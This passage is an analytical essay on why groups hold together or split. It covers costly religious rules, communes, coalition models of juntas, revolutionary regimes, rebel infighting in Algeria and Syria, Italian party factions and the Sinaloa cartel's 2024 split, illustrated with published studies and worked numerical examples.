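There are good reasons to believe this explanation. Abolishing slavery would satisfy every member of a group that wants it abolished, whereas people dividing a sum of money gain only at each other's expense. People committed to a cause also need little pay or supervision. The Icarians who spent years in log huts kept working for a commune that could offer them very little, which hired workers probably would not have done. Outsiders can break up a clique that stays together for the salaries by offering higher ones, but committed people are hard to bribe. In surveys by Ginges and colleagues, offers of money made moral absolutists angrier.

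All this depends on the members sharing the values. A group of dedicated people is pleasant to belong to, so it also attracts free riders. Believers cannot identify them by asking, since anyone can claim to believe. The group needs a test that believers will accept and free riders will not think worth the trouble.

### How a costly rule keeps out free riders

A costly signal is a sacrifice that shows commitment because committed members are willing to make it and uncommitted ones are not. The economist Laurence Iannaccone used this idea, in articles published in 1992 and 1994, to explain why strict churches often do well. Such churches tell their members what to wear, what to eat and which pleasures to give up. These rules do not raise money or maintain the building, and one might expect them only to drive people away.

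Iannaccone argues that the rules help partly by driving some people away. A church can't easily measure how much effort its members put into worship or into helping a sick neighbour, but everyone can see who follows the dress code. People who care little about the church won't follow it, and those who remain are more devoted on average and get more out of belonging. The rules also make life outside the church less attractive, and members who give up drinking and dancing have more time for church activities such as choir practice.

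A hypothetical congregation has 50 committed and 50 uncommitted members, all of whom enjoy it more when a larger share of the members are committed. If every member were committed, belonging would be worth 100 units to a committed person and 30 to an uncommitted one. With only half committed, it is worth half as much, 50 and 15. The pastor then introduces a rule that reduces the value of belonging by the same amount, *c*, for every member and produces nothing.

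| Cost of the rule (*c*) | Who stays | Value of belonging to a committed member, after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 committed, 25 uncommitted | 47 |
| 35 | 50 committed | 65 |
| 60 | 50 committed | 40 |
| 110 | Nobody | – |

A rule that places a burden of 20 units on each member leaves the committed members slightly worse off. Uncommitted members start to leave because they were getting only 15 units from the congregation, but each departure improves the congregation for those who remain. After 25 have left, two-thirds of the members are committed. Belonging is then worth 20 units to an uncommitted person, which equals the burden, so the departures stop. The committed members now bear the burden of the rule and still support free riders.

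Once the required sacrifice exceeds 30, uncommitted people would not join even a congregation made up entirely of believers. Between 30 and 50, the committed members are better off than they were without the rule, although the sacrifice itself is wasted. Between 50 and 100, they would have preferred the old, lax congregation, but they stay if their only alternative is no church, and above 100 they leave too.

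Usually they can also found a church with the same doctrine and a rule that costs 35. In the mathematical model of this kind of competition in *The Economics of Religious Communities* (Carvalho and Sacks, 2021), a leader without rivals can raise demands until members hardly care whether they stay or go, but competing leaders lower their demands towards the level that suits members best. A group that demands far more than it needs to is therefore at risk of a schism, even if everyone in it believes the doctrine.

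Iannaccone tested the theory on American survey data from 1986 to 1990. Members of stricter churches attended more often, gave more money and prayed more. But they may have joined because they liked strictness, and a survey cannot easily rule this out.

In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (2013), Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues therefore tested the mechanism in a laboratory, on students who shared no doctrine. In groups of four, each student divided ten tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner 1 experimental dollar. A token in the group account paid each of the four members 0.40, so the group received 1.60 in total, but the contributor gave up 1 dollar and got back only 0.40. In some rounds, students first chose to sacrifice between 5 and 45 per cent of their private return, which went to nobody, and the researchers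 grouped them with others who had made similar choices.

Free riders made up 9.1 per cent of the students in groups that sacrificed more than the minimum, and 40.6 per cent of those in the other groups. In the groups with the largest sacrifices, students contributed an average of 7 tokens in the first such round. Other students, whom the researchers randomly assigned to a large sacrifice, contributed only about 4. Much of the effect therefore came from who chose to join. Students in groups with larger sacrifices also earned slightly more on average, though they risked losing money if a free rider joined.

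Demanding sacrifices can build trust without shared belief, so people who are in a group for the money can use them too. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) recounts an argument that African traders who converted to Islam won the trust of merchants from North Africa and the Middle East, and thereby gained access to credit. Daily prayer and a month of fasting were a heavy burden for anyone who meant to cheat. Such sacrifices show that a person values membership, but not whether they value it for the faith or for the credit.

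### Communes and kibbutzim

In 1972, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter published a comparison of 30 nineteenth-century American communities. She counted a community as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, and nine did. The successful ones more often required members to give up comforts, hand over their property, loosen their ties to family and outsiders, and take part in shared rituals and confession. Critics object that the 25-year standard is arbitrary and ignores whether a community achieved what its members had joined for.

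All of Kanter's successful communities were religious, so her comparison cannot separate the effect of their practices from the effect of their faith. Religious communes also lasted longer in larger samples. Among 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900, 63 per cent of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found that, in a sample of 200 nineteenth-century communes, religious ones were two to four times as likely as secular ones to survive any given year.

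In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) examined whether demanding more sacrifice from members explains why religious communes outlasted secular ones. They used records of the rules and rituals of 83 communes to count the demands each made, such as giving up alcohol, tobacco or certain foods, dressing alike, surrendering possessions or avoiding outsiders. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Religious communes with more demands also lasted longer, but the number of demands was not clearly related to how long secular communes lasted.

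The secular result is awkward for the theory, because a ban on tobacco should put off a free rider from a socialist commune as much as from a religious one. Sosis's explanation is that people do not judge a sacred rule by its usefulness. Members of a secular commune can ask what the tobacco ban achieves, and they may resent it if its only purpose is to test them. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer another explanation. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest does not prove them wrong, whereas members of a secular commune expect a better life on earth and can see whether they have it. There may also be a statistical reason, since most secular communes failed so quickly that their lifespans varied little.

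If either of the first two explanations is right, a revolutionary party has the same disadvantages as a secular commune. It promises results in this world, and its members joined because they had a theory about what works.

Ruffle and Sosis looked for the effect of ritual among members of Israeli kibbutzim. A kibbutz traditionally divides its income equally and pays for everyone's food, housing and electricity, so members have many chances to free ride. At the time there were about 270 kibbutzim, 16 of them religious. The researchers paired each member with an anonymous partner from the same kibbutz, and both decided how much to take from a shared sum of money. The researchers increased whatever was left by half and divided it between the two. If their requests added up to more than the shared sum, both got nothing.

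Religious men took less than religious women, secular men or secular women. Orthodox Judaism obliges men, but not women, to pray together every day, and the men who went to synagogue daily were the most cooperative. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women. This suggests that the shared ritual mattered as well as the faith, since the men and women presumably believed much the same things. But the researchers did not assign anyone to attend synagogue, and men who were already more cooperative may have been more willing to go.

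Ritual may produce commitment as well as reveal it. Some religions require prayers that nobody else observes, so they cannot signal commitment to other members. *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, an article that models how demanding a ritual must be to keep free riders out, also considers why groups require private rituals. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that people who perform them may be convincing themselves.

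*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) found weaker evidence that religion helps modern communes survive. It traced 454 American communes from a 1995 directory, of which 85 had disbanded by 2000. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others, but religion no longer had a statistically significant effect after adjusting for other characteristics. Older and larger communes were more likely to survive, and those that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Demands such as a joining fee or shared income had no significant effect either.

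This finding weakens the case for religion less than it seems to. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 233 communes. In that sample, the estimated odds of survival were still about 1.5 times as high for religious communes, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The directory also left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the strictest and longest-lived communities. If religion helps communes last, comparing communes of the same age removes part of its effect.

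None of these studies counted schisms. Kanter, Sosis and Bressler, and Bader and colleagues measured how long communes survived, and Ruffle and Sosis measured how generously people treated one partner. A commune that expelled a third of its members, or lost half of them to a rival, could still count as a survivor. The very strict Schmiedeleut Hutterites have lasted for generations, but they split in 1992. The limited evidence on schism suggests that strict groups, if anything, split more often, since the denominations in a liberal federation in Sutton and Chaves's study split less often than comparable ones outside it. Strict demands probably help a group get work out of its members and survive hard times, but they have not been shown to prevent splits.

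### When strictness stops and when it keeps rising

The obligation to attend synagogue daily has a fixed limit. An observant man prays three times a day, everyone can see whether he has come, and he gains little by coming a fourth time. Nearly any healthy man can meet the demand if he wants to. Rules of this kind can stay the same for centuries, because a member who has met them doesn't need to do more to prove his commitment.

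The economist Eli Berman examined Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose members support one another with charity and a kind of mutual insurance. Men showed their commitment by studying full time in religious academies instead of taking jobs, on average until the age of 40, much longer than ultra-Orthodox men in other countries. Berman attributes the longer study to government subsidies, which made membership more attractive and so led members to make larger sacrifices to prove they were sincere.

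This could happen in the congregation example if a donor gave every member benefits worth 20 units. An uncommitted person would then gain up to 50 units from joining instead of 30, so a rule that demands a sacrifice of 35 units would no longer keep free riders out. If the congregation raised the sacrifice to 55 units, a committed member would get 100 + 20 − 55, or 65 units, the same as before the donation, because the extra sacrifice would cancel out the gift.

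When any group becomes rich or powerful, a given sacrifice becomes weaker evidence of a member's commitment, because opportunists will endure more to share in the benefits.

Strictness can also rise because the membership changes. In Carvalho and Sacks's model, each person has one unit of time and can spend it outside the community or give a share of it, *s*, to the group. With some convenient numbers, a member's payoff is:

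(1 − *s*) + *θ*√*X*

Here *X* is the total time the group receives, in a community of size 1, and *θ* measures how much the person values what the group provides. Let *θ* be 0.6 for moderates and 0.9 for highly committed people. Anyone who leaves gets a payoff of 1.

If everyone belongs, *X* equals *s*, and moderates stay as long as 0.6√*s* is at least *s*. The most that the leader can demand of them is therefore 36 per cent of their time. If only the highly committed belong, and they make up a share *p* of the community, the leader can demand 0.81*p* from each of them, which adds up to 0.81*p*² in total. A leader who wants as much time as possible from the community compares this total with 0.36:

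- If half of the community is highly committed, a group without moderates would bring in only 0.20, so the leader keeps the demand at 36 per cent and everyone stays.
- If four-fifths are highly committed, it would bring in 0.52, so the leader raises the demand to about 65 per cent and the moderates leave.

The change comes suddenly, when highly committed members exceed two-thirds of the community. Their share can rise without anyone becoming more devout, because moderates may leave. The moderates may join the wider society, or they may split the community by following another leader into a new group.

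This leader at least sets one demand for everyone and announces it in advance. In a purity spiral, rivals judge one another's commitment, and no one can say when a sacrifice is large enough. A strict group is probably safest if its demands are fixed, visible and within every member's reach, and if nobody can gain rank by exceeding them. Even then, success may attract opportunists and create pressure for harsher tests.

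### A common enemy

Pressure from outsiders can also hold a group together. The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in the early twentieth century that conflict with an enemy pulls a group's members closer and makes them put their quarrels aside. Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, developed the idea in 1956, arguing that members must already agree on the basics and see the danger as a threat to all of them. Otherwise an attack may break the group up. Coser also thought that small groups in constant struggle become intolerant of dissent and expel dissenters, so conflict with an enemy may unite a group through a purge.

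Experiments support the idea that conflict with outsiders makes groups more cohesive. ProSocial World's *Does Conflict Drive Cooperation?* (2017) describes an experiment by Puurtinen and Mappes in which people cooperated more within their groups when the groups were in conflict with each other. In *Outgroup threat and the emergence of cohesive groups* (2021), Lang and colleagues randomly assigned 864 people in six countries to face a threat from another group, a threat from the environment or no threat. They measured how close together people stood and how much they copied one another's movements, to learn how individuals become a group that will act together. They conclude that conflict between groups generally goes with more cohesion, but that there is only preliminary evidence that it leads people to extreme self-sacrifice.

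Outside the laboratory, the pattern is less consistent. Stein's *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) reviewed research from four disciplines and found that external conflict does not always unite a group, because the effect depends on several other factors. A later review, *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), links conflict to stronger emotional bonds, more self-sacrifice, and more stereotyping of both sides.

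The unity may also be shallow. According to a summary of *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?*, people facing a foreign threat identified more with their nation, but mostly by becoming more hostile to the foreigners rather than fonder of their compatriots. They did not generally become less attached to their political parties. If this holds for smaller groups, factions may stop fighting during a period of danger but survive it intact.

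A group's cohesion also depends on whether its enemy spares people who leave. In Carvalho and Sacks's model, hostility towards a whole community makes it stricter and more cohesive, while hostility towards active members alone drives moderates out and can leave behind an extreme, isolated sect. With the numbers used above, if discrimination makes time spent outside worth a fifth less to everyone in the community, members or not, moderates will give the group up to 56 per cent of their time instead of 36 per cent. But if people can escape the discrimination by leaving, moderates will leave however little the leader demands. Offering deserters an amnesty may therefore weaken a rebel group more than punishing everybody who ever belonged to it.

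An enemy certainly does not guarantee internal peace. The United Red Army killed its own members while the police were hunting the group.

### After the enemy is beaten

Simmel warned that complete victory can be bad for a group, because it removes the danger that kept the members united. Irish republicans, for example, fought British rule from 1919 until a truce in July 1921. The treaty that followed gave most of Ireland its own government, but required members of its parliament to swear an oath that included fidelity to the king. The republicans' assembly approved the treaty in January 1922 by 64 votes to 57, and by the end of June its supporters and opponents were fighting a civil war. In Poland, the Solidarity movement defeated the communists in the election of June 1989. In November 1990, two of the movement's leading figures, Lech Wałęsa and Tadeusz Mazowiecki, ran against each other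 for president.

People can agree on what they oppose without agreeing on what should replace it. While their enemy is in power, they can put off that choice, and arguing about it may seem irresponsible. Once they win, they have to decide. They also have offices to compete for, and leaving the group is safer.

In the earlier calculation, dissenters with a 30 per cent chance of getting their way stay only if they would lose more than 70 units by leaving. Suppose they would lose 30 units in friends and property, and another 50 because the enemy could destroy them more easily once they were on their own. They stay, because the total is 80. Once the enemy has gone, they would lose only 30 by leaving, so they leave even though their opinions haven't changed.

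Famous splits after a victory do not show how often victory leads to a split. Some revolutionary parties have governed for decades after winning, though many of them soon faced new enemies at home or abroad. Simmel thought it could even be wise for leaders to make sure some enemies remained. A ruling group that takes this advice may stay united by harming whoever it chooses as the enemy.

Victory also makes membership a weaker sign of commitment. Under the tsar, people who joined the Bolsheviks risked prison or exile, which put off most of those who did not believe in the cause. Once the party had taken power, membership could lead to a job and better rations. The party grew from about 24,000 members at the start of 1917 to more than 700,000 by March 1921, when it had largely won the civil war. Later that year its leaders reviewed the whole membership and expelled well over a hundred thousand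 people, many for careerism or inactivity.

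## Value-driven and interest-driven groups compared

The Bolshevik leaders who expelled careerists in 1921 doubted that people who had joined for jobs and rations would stay loyal in a crisis. A group made up entirely of careerists would have trouble even in good times, because with fewer members, each remaining member would get a larger share of the rewards.

### When selfish partners expel one another

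The economist Gordon Tullock argued that a junta, a small group of officers who rule together, would tend to shrink to one man as its members plotted against each other. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006; revised version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin work out when the shrinking would stop. They consider regimes with no rules for an orderly transfer of power and nothing to prevent some members of the ruling group from removing others.

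In the model, each member has some amount of power, such as soldiers or money. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest and divide the rewards among themselves in proportion to their power. They may promise one another that this purge will be the last, but nobody can enforce the promise, so each member has to consider who would be expelled next before joining a plot.

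In this theory, a coalition is stable if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable itself. Because the definition refers to itself, one applies it to the smallest groups first. A single ruler is stable because there is nobody left to expel. Two members with powers of 3 and 4 are not stable, because the stronger has more than half of the total power and can expel the weaker.

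Suppose members A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Expelling anyone takes more than half the group's total power, so no member can do it alone, but any two can. If A and B expelled C, B would have more than half of the remaining power and would then expel A. A foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

A fourth member joins with a power of 10, bringing the total to 22, so expelling anyone takes more than 11. The original three have 12 between them and know they would be stable on their own, so they expel the newcomer. Member 3's share of the rewards rises from 3/22, about 14 per cent, to 3/12, or 25 per cent. The newcomer cannot expel anyone first, because nobody will help. Even in a coalition with 4 and 5, the newcomer would hold 10 of the 19 units of power and could expel both of them afterwards.

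The strongest member can thus be the first to be removed. This may help explain why dictators give political loyalists posts that require competence, a practice that *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists among the common patterns of dictatorship.

A weak recruit can be just as disruptive. If the newcomer had a power of 2 instead of 10, expelling anyone would take a combined power of more than 7. Members 2, 3 and 4 have 9 between them and would be stable together, so they would expel 5. Member 3 would then get a third of the rewards instead of a quarter. Although the recruit would threaten nobody, members 3 and 4 would prefer it to 5 because it would take a smaller share.

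If the members have nearly equal power, only certain group sizes are stable:

- In a group of two, the slightly stronger member expels the other.
- A group of three is stable, for the same reason as 3, 4 and 5.
- In a group of four or five, any three members have more than half of the power and would be stable, so three of them expel the others.
- In a group of six, the three strongest have just over half, and do the same.
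- In a group of seven, three members are too few. A plot would need at least four, but a group of four, five or six would then shrink to three. The plotters who would lose their places refuse to join, so all seven stay.

The next stable size is 15, and each one after that is twice the previous size plus one. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. This fits what happened in Rome after Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus began to share power in about 60 BC. Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and four years later the other two were at war.

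One suitable case proves little, however, and the exact stable sizes depend on differences in power too small to measure. If the members had exactly equal power, neither member of a pair would have more than half, so pairs would be stable. Two members could then safely expel a third, and the stable sizes would be two, four and eight. A rule that makes expulsion harder can also make a group less stable. If expelling someone took more than two-thirds of the power, the members with power 4 and 5 could still expel the member with power 3, and they could now do it safely because neither could then expel the other.

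Unlike the model's members, real groups can also make promises that others believe. Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) explains how a ruling party helps make such promises believable. If the party controls who gets office, and everyone expects it to last, an ambitious politician who is passed over this year can wait for the next round. Colleagues with a future in the party also have less reason to plot against the dictator. *Ruling Parties and Durable Authoritarianism*, an analysis of 135 regimes between 1975 and 2000, found that regimes with well-established parties lasted longer. In Egypt and Malaysia, the dominant party settled disputes among leaders and kept influential ones from defecting.

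### The same members with a shared goal

Suppose that the members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 care only about advancing a cause, not about rewards, and that each unit of power does one unit of work for it. Together they do 22 units. If they expelled the strongest member, they would do only 12, which everyone who remained would consider worse. Nobody wants a larger share or has to strike first for fear that someone else wants one.

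This changes if they disagree about the cause. If the other three think the strongest member's work neither helps nor harms it, they count only their own 12 units and do not care whether that member stays. If they think each unit of that work undoes one of theirs, they count 2 units if the member stays and 12 if they expel the member. The selfish group expelled its strongest member whatever that member did, but the committed group does so only if it thinks the member is harming the cause.

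Distrust can lead to expulsion too, because members cannot easily tell who is sincere. If the strongest member might be an opportunist who would take over and leave nothing for the cause, the others do best to keep that member when the chance of this is below 10/22 (about 45 per cent) and to expel the member when it is higher. Committed people can also want to remove a comrade because they think he is careless or an informer, or because each sincerely believes she would lead the movement better.

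A shared goal can even remove a protection that selfish members have. In the selfish group of three, member 5 was safe because member 3 did not trust member 4. If 3 and 4 share a doctrine and trust each other completely, they can expel 5 without fearing what happens next. An unpopular member may therefore be safer in a group where everyone is equally suspicious than in one where most of the others are close comrades.

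### Ruling parties in four African countries

*Beyond Patronage* (Levitsky and Way, 2012) compares two ruling parties that relied on patronage, the exchange of jobs and favours for support, with two that came to power through guerrilla war. All four had ruled for at least a decade by 1990, and all later faced an economic crisis, foreign pressure to democratise and a strong opposition. The patronage-based parties in Zambia and Kenya fell apart, while the former guerrilla parties in Zimbabwe and Mozambique stayed together and kept power.

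Zambia's United National Independence Party won independence from Britain largely by negotiation. An earlier version of the paper, Levitsky and Way (2010), describes how its leader, Kenneth Kaunda, used government resources to hold together a broad coalition of ethnic and regional groups. The economy shrank by nearly a fifth between 1981 and 1986, and the government had less and less to hand out. After an opposition movement formed in July 1990, ministers, members of parliament and local politicians joined it in large numbers. One of them explained that "only a stupid fly … follows a dead body to the grave." Twenty of the opposition's candidates in 1991 were current or former ruling-party members of parliament. Kaunda lost the presidential election by a wide margin.

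In Kenya, many politicians deserted the ruling party, KANU, in 1991 and 1992, when they expected it to lose the country's first multiparty election in decades. KANU won with the help of fraud and a divided opposition, and many opposition members of parliament then rejoined it. The party finally split in 2002, when President Daniel arap Moi announced his retirement and chose an inexperienced successor. Several leading figures who had wanted the nomination left. By the end of that year, at least half of the party's leaders from the 1990s had joined the opposition, which won the election easily.

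About 30,000 people died in the guerrilla war that brought Zimbabwe's ruling party, ZANU, to power. The party's leader, Robert Mugabe, had spent 11 years in prison, and veterans of the war still ran the party and the security forces two decades after independence. In 2000 voters rejected the government's draft constitution, and surveys suggested that Mugabe would lose a presidential election. Many in the leadership were unhappy with him, but none of any importance defected. The party and the army united behind a campaign of violence and vote-rigging that kept him in office in 2002.

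Levitsky and Way think violent struggle binds a party together by creating friendships and a shared identity, and by giving its leaders the authority to impose discipline. People who fought or went to prison together tend to see desertion as treason. Patronage still helps, and Levitsky and Way expect the most durable regimes to have both patronage and a history of violent struggle.

They also expect the effect to fade as the people who fought the war die. Later events in Zimbabwe partly support this. Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Joice Mujuru, in 2014, although she was a war veteran. The party expelled her the following year, and she founded a rival party. In 2017 the army removed Mugabe after he dismissed another vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who then succeeded him. The ruling party stayed in power throughout.

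### Twenty revolutionary regimes

Four parties are too few to settle much, so the same researchers analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022), which gives the main results, classifies 20 of 355 autocracies since 1900 as revolutionary, meaning that a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old regime by force and then tried to transform society. The 20 include Russia, China, Cuba and Iran, but not Nazi Germany or any regime founded by a military coup.

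Seventy-one per cent of the revolutionary regimes lasted 30 years or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others. In any given year, the revolutionary regimes broke down at about a fifth of the others' rate. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for the rest.

Revolutionary regimes may last longer partly because they are more often ruled by a party. In their supplement, Lachapelle and colleagues report a correlation of 0.345 between revolutionary origins and party rule, and party regimes in general tend to last longer. But when Levitsky and Way compared revolutionary regimes only with other party regimes, the revolutionary ones still had less than half the yearly risk of collapse.

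In Levitsky and Way's explanation, shared values hold a ruling group together mostly indirectly, by leading it into conflict. Leaders with a strong ideology take risks that leaders who only wanted power would avoid, such as seizing foreign companies or exporting the revolution. These measures provoke enemies, and 17 of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. The danger then makes the leaders unite, build a loyal army and destroy rival organisations. Four of the regimes did not survive this stage: Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and the first Taliban government in Afghanistan.

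Three other governments, in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, started with radical reforms but scaled them back to avoid a fight. They had fewer enemies and more internal trouble. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and Algeria's had several damaging splits in the 1960s. In each country, the leaders also lacked a shared ideology, so it is hard to tell whether they split because they had no common doctrine or no common enemy.

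Mexico is a slightly better case for separating the two. Its revolutionaries had no shared ideology either, according to Levitsky and Way, but they fought a long civil war, and their regime lasted 85 years. Its ruling party distributed a lot of patronage and had no major defection between 1952 and 1987. A party can evidently stay united for decades without agreeing on much, at least while it keeps winning.

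### Does a purge count as disunity?

Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if its senior members rarely defect to the opposition, even in a crisis, and if few people follow those who do. The losers of internal struggles must keep quiet or close ranks, but the struggles can be violent. By this definition, Stalin's Soviet Union was highly cohesive. Stalin purged 90 per cent of the top military officers in 1937 and 1938, and the army did not rebel. Levitsky and Way argue that Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot could carry out such purges without a schism only because their parties were unusually united.

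That is a reasonable way to study why regimes survive, but it leaves out much of what a member would mean by unity. Nikita Khrushchev told the Soviet party in 1956 that 98 of the 139 people elected to its central committee in 1934 had been arrested and shot. A group that loses most of its leadership this way has stopped acting together, even if nobody founds a rival party. Counting purges as well as schisms would make several of the longest-lived revolutionary regimes look much less cohesive.

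It would not change the verdict on all of them. Levitsky and Way point out that revolutionary governments in Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua and Vietnam had no purges of this kind. (Cuba did imprison more than thirty members of a pro-Soviet "microfaction" in 1968, which was a purge on a smaller scale.)

The absence of defections also doesn't show that the leaders agreed. In the 1920s Trotsky despised Stalin and had enough prestige to challenge him, but he pledged loyalty to the group that had excluded him from the leadership. Levitsky and Way attribute this to fear of splitting the party while foreign enemies threatened it. By then the Bolsheviks had also destroyed the other socialist parties, so a defector had no other socialist party to join. Leaving was far less risky for a Zambian minister, who could join an opposition that was about to win.

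### Rebels who fight for a cause and rebels who fight for loot

Rebel groups allow a closer comparison of motives, because some can pay their fighters and others can't. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein compared the two kinds in *Inside Rebellion* (2007). A group with diamonds, drug money or a foreign sponsor can reward recruits immediately, so it attracts people who want to be paid. A group without money can only make promises about what will happen after victory. It grows more slowly, but its recruits are more likely to believe in the cause or trust the leaders.

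Weinstein compared the National Resistance Army in Uganda, which started with very little, with Renamo in Mozambique, which Rhodesia and then South Africa supported. He also compared the main body of the Shining Path, a Maoist party in Peru, with its branch in a coca-growing valley. The groups with easy access to money treated civilians worse. Their leaders could not discipline fighters who had come for loot, because these fighters would have left.

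But groups that were disciplined towards civilians did not always stay united. The Shining Path was among the most doctrinaire rebel groups. After the police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, he called for a peace agreement, and the party split into those who obeyed him and those who fought on. Renamo, which Weinstein regarded as opportunistic, remained largely intact until the war ended in 1992 and then became Mozambique's main opposition party.

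Walter, in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, argues that a strong ideology helps rebels recruit fighters, keep them loyal, and convince supporters that the leaders will not become corrupt once they win. But the most extreme groups are the most likely to kill other rebels, according to Hafez (2017) in *Fratricidal Rebels*.

His main case is Algeria. In January 1992 the army stopped an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win, and a civil war followed. The Armed Islamic Group (GIA) rejected democracy as heresy and wanted to destroy the whole state and anyone who worked for it. The Islamic Salvation Army (AIS), founded in July 1994, wanted to restore the elections and mostly limited its attacks to soldiers, police and officials. The two Islamist groups competed for the same supporters.

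In May 1995 the GIA gave the AIS's leaders a month to repent and join it, and in January 1996 it declared war on them. The GIA was also killing its own members. In November 1995 it executed two well-known politicians who had joined it the year before, and that year it also executed about a hundred people it accused of attacking civilians. One commander left after refusing an order to target the families of police officers. Members of another breakaway group killed the GIA's leader, Djamel Zitouni, in 1996. At least 76 massacres of civilians took place from late 1996, mostly in areas where the GIA operated, and some of the victims were relatives of fighters who had left it. The AIS declared a ceasefire in 1997 to avoid fighting the GIA and the government at once.

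Hafez explains the killing by what he calls a paradox of closeness and distance. A secular party would have had little appeal to the GIA's fighters, but the AIS shared their religion and much of their background, so its criticism of the massacres could win them over. Its success would also have left the GIA with nothing, because the AIS wanted to re-enter the political system that the GIA wanted to abolish. The AIS was in the same position but did not respond with a campaign of killing.

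Hafez also tests three explanations based on self-interest:

| If rebels fight each other for power or money, we should find | What happened in Algeria |
|---|---|
| They do it when the government is weak | The killing grew between 1995 and 1997, while the government was recovering |
| A strong group attacks a weak one | The GIA had an estimated 2,000 to 5,000 fighters in 1994–95, and the AIS 4,000 to 8,000 |
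| They fight where the resources are | The oil and gas fields were far from the fighting, with 45,000 soldiers guarding them |

This evidence makes a simple contest for resources a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out self-interest. The estimates of strength are rough, and the GIA may have overestimated its own. Rebel commanders also taxed road traffic and ran extortion rackets. Hafez presents Algeria as a test of whether the theory is plausible, and he finds the same pattern in al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State in *Fratricidal Jihadists* (2018).

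Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019), in *Fratricide in rebel movements*, used data on clashes between many rebel groups in Syria's civil war to study which pairs fought each other. Ideology and power both appeared to matter, since pairs fought more often when they were further apart in ideology or unequal in size. Sharing a foreign sponsor did not seem to prevent fighting.

Most of these clashes were between separate organisations, so they do not directly measure how often a single group splits. Hafez also compares two kinds of committed rebel, rather than believers with mercenaries. The AIS fought for a cause too, but one that allowed compromise, and that openness to compromise may matter more than whether a group has a cause at all.

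### Policy and office in Italian parties

In a democracy, researchers can see both what a faction believes and which posts it receives. Ceron's study of Italian factions weighs the two against each other. It measures how far a faction is from its party on policy by comparing the motions that factions put to party congresses.

Whether a faction leaves its party depends partly on how much it values posts relative to policy. Suppose a faction loses one unit for each step between its own policy and the party's, and gains one for each post it holds. If it leaves, it gets the policy it wants but no posts, and loses 3 units from lost votes, for a total of −3. A faction with three posts that is two steps away gets 3 − 2 = 1 by staying, so it stays. At eight steps it gets 3 − 8 = −5 by staying, so it would leave unless the leader offered it at least three more posts. A faction that didn't care about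 posts would leave at any distance over three steps, and the leader could keep it only by changing the policy.

The Italian Socialist Party lost part of its left wing in this way. In December 1963 the party joined a government led by the Christian Democrats and received several ministries, its first since 1947, so it had more posts to give out. But 25 of its deputies refused to support the government, and in January 1964 the left founded a new party. The posts might have held together a faction that wanted office, but the left objected to accepting them.

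The motive for an earlier split is less clear. In January 1947 Giuseppe Saragat led a walkout of Italian Socialists who opposed the party's alliance with the Communists. By December his new party was in the government and the old one was not. Saragat may have left on principle and been rewarded for it, or he may have left because he expected to gain government posts.

### The Sinaloa cartel

Mexico's drug cartels are among the most interest-driven large organisations, and they have split repeatedly. The International Crisis Group, a research organisation, counted 76 criminal groups active in Mexico in 2010 and 205 in 2020. Many of the new groups, though not all, were splinters.

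Drug cartels often split after losing a leader. When soldiers arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva in January 2008, his brothers suspected that their partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán had betrayed him, so they pulled their organisation out of the Sinaloa cartel and went to war with it. The Zetas began as the Gulf cartel's armed wing, grew powerful after the cartel's leader went to prison, and broke away in 2010. The Gulf cartel then allied itself with Sinaloa, its old enemy, to fight the Zetas.

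By 2024 Guzmán was serving a life sentence in the United States. His sons, known as the Chapitos, ran one of the Sinaloa cartel's two main parts, and his former partner Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada ran the other. On 25 July 2024 a small plane landed near El Paso, Texas, and American agents arrested Zambada and one of the sons, Joaquín Guzmán López. Zambada said that Guzmán López had lured him to a meeting, kidnapped him and flown him across the border.

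Open war between the two sides began in Culiacán on 9 September 2024. More than 1,800 people were killed in the state of Sinaloa over the following year, and many others disappeared. Zambada pleaded guilty to US charges in August 2025. Guzmán López pleaded guilty in December and admitted the kidnapping. He had hoped it would earn him and one of his brothers lenient treatment. The Chapitos, meanwhile, reportedly sought help from the rival Jalisco cartel. The fighting continued into 2026.

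Neither side accused the other of betraying what the cartel stood for. American prosecutors could offer Guzmán López something worth more to him than the partnership, much as the opposition could with Zambian ministers. The theory of stable coalitions also partly fits, since it predicts that a partnership of two unequal members will be unstable. But it does not explain why Zambada and the Guzmán family worked together for decades. They may have trusted each other, or gained too much from cooperation to risk losing it.

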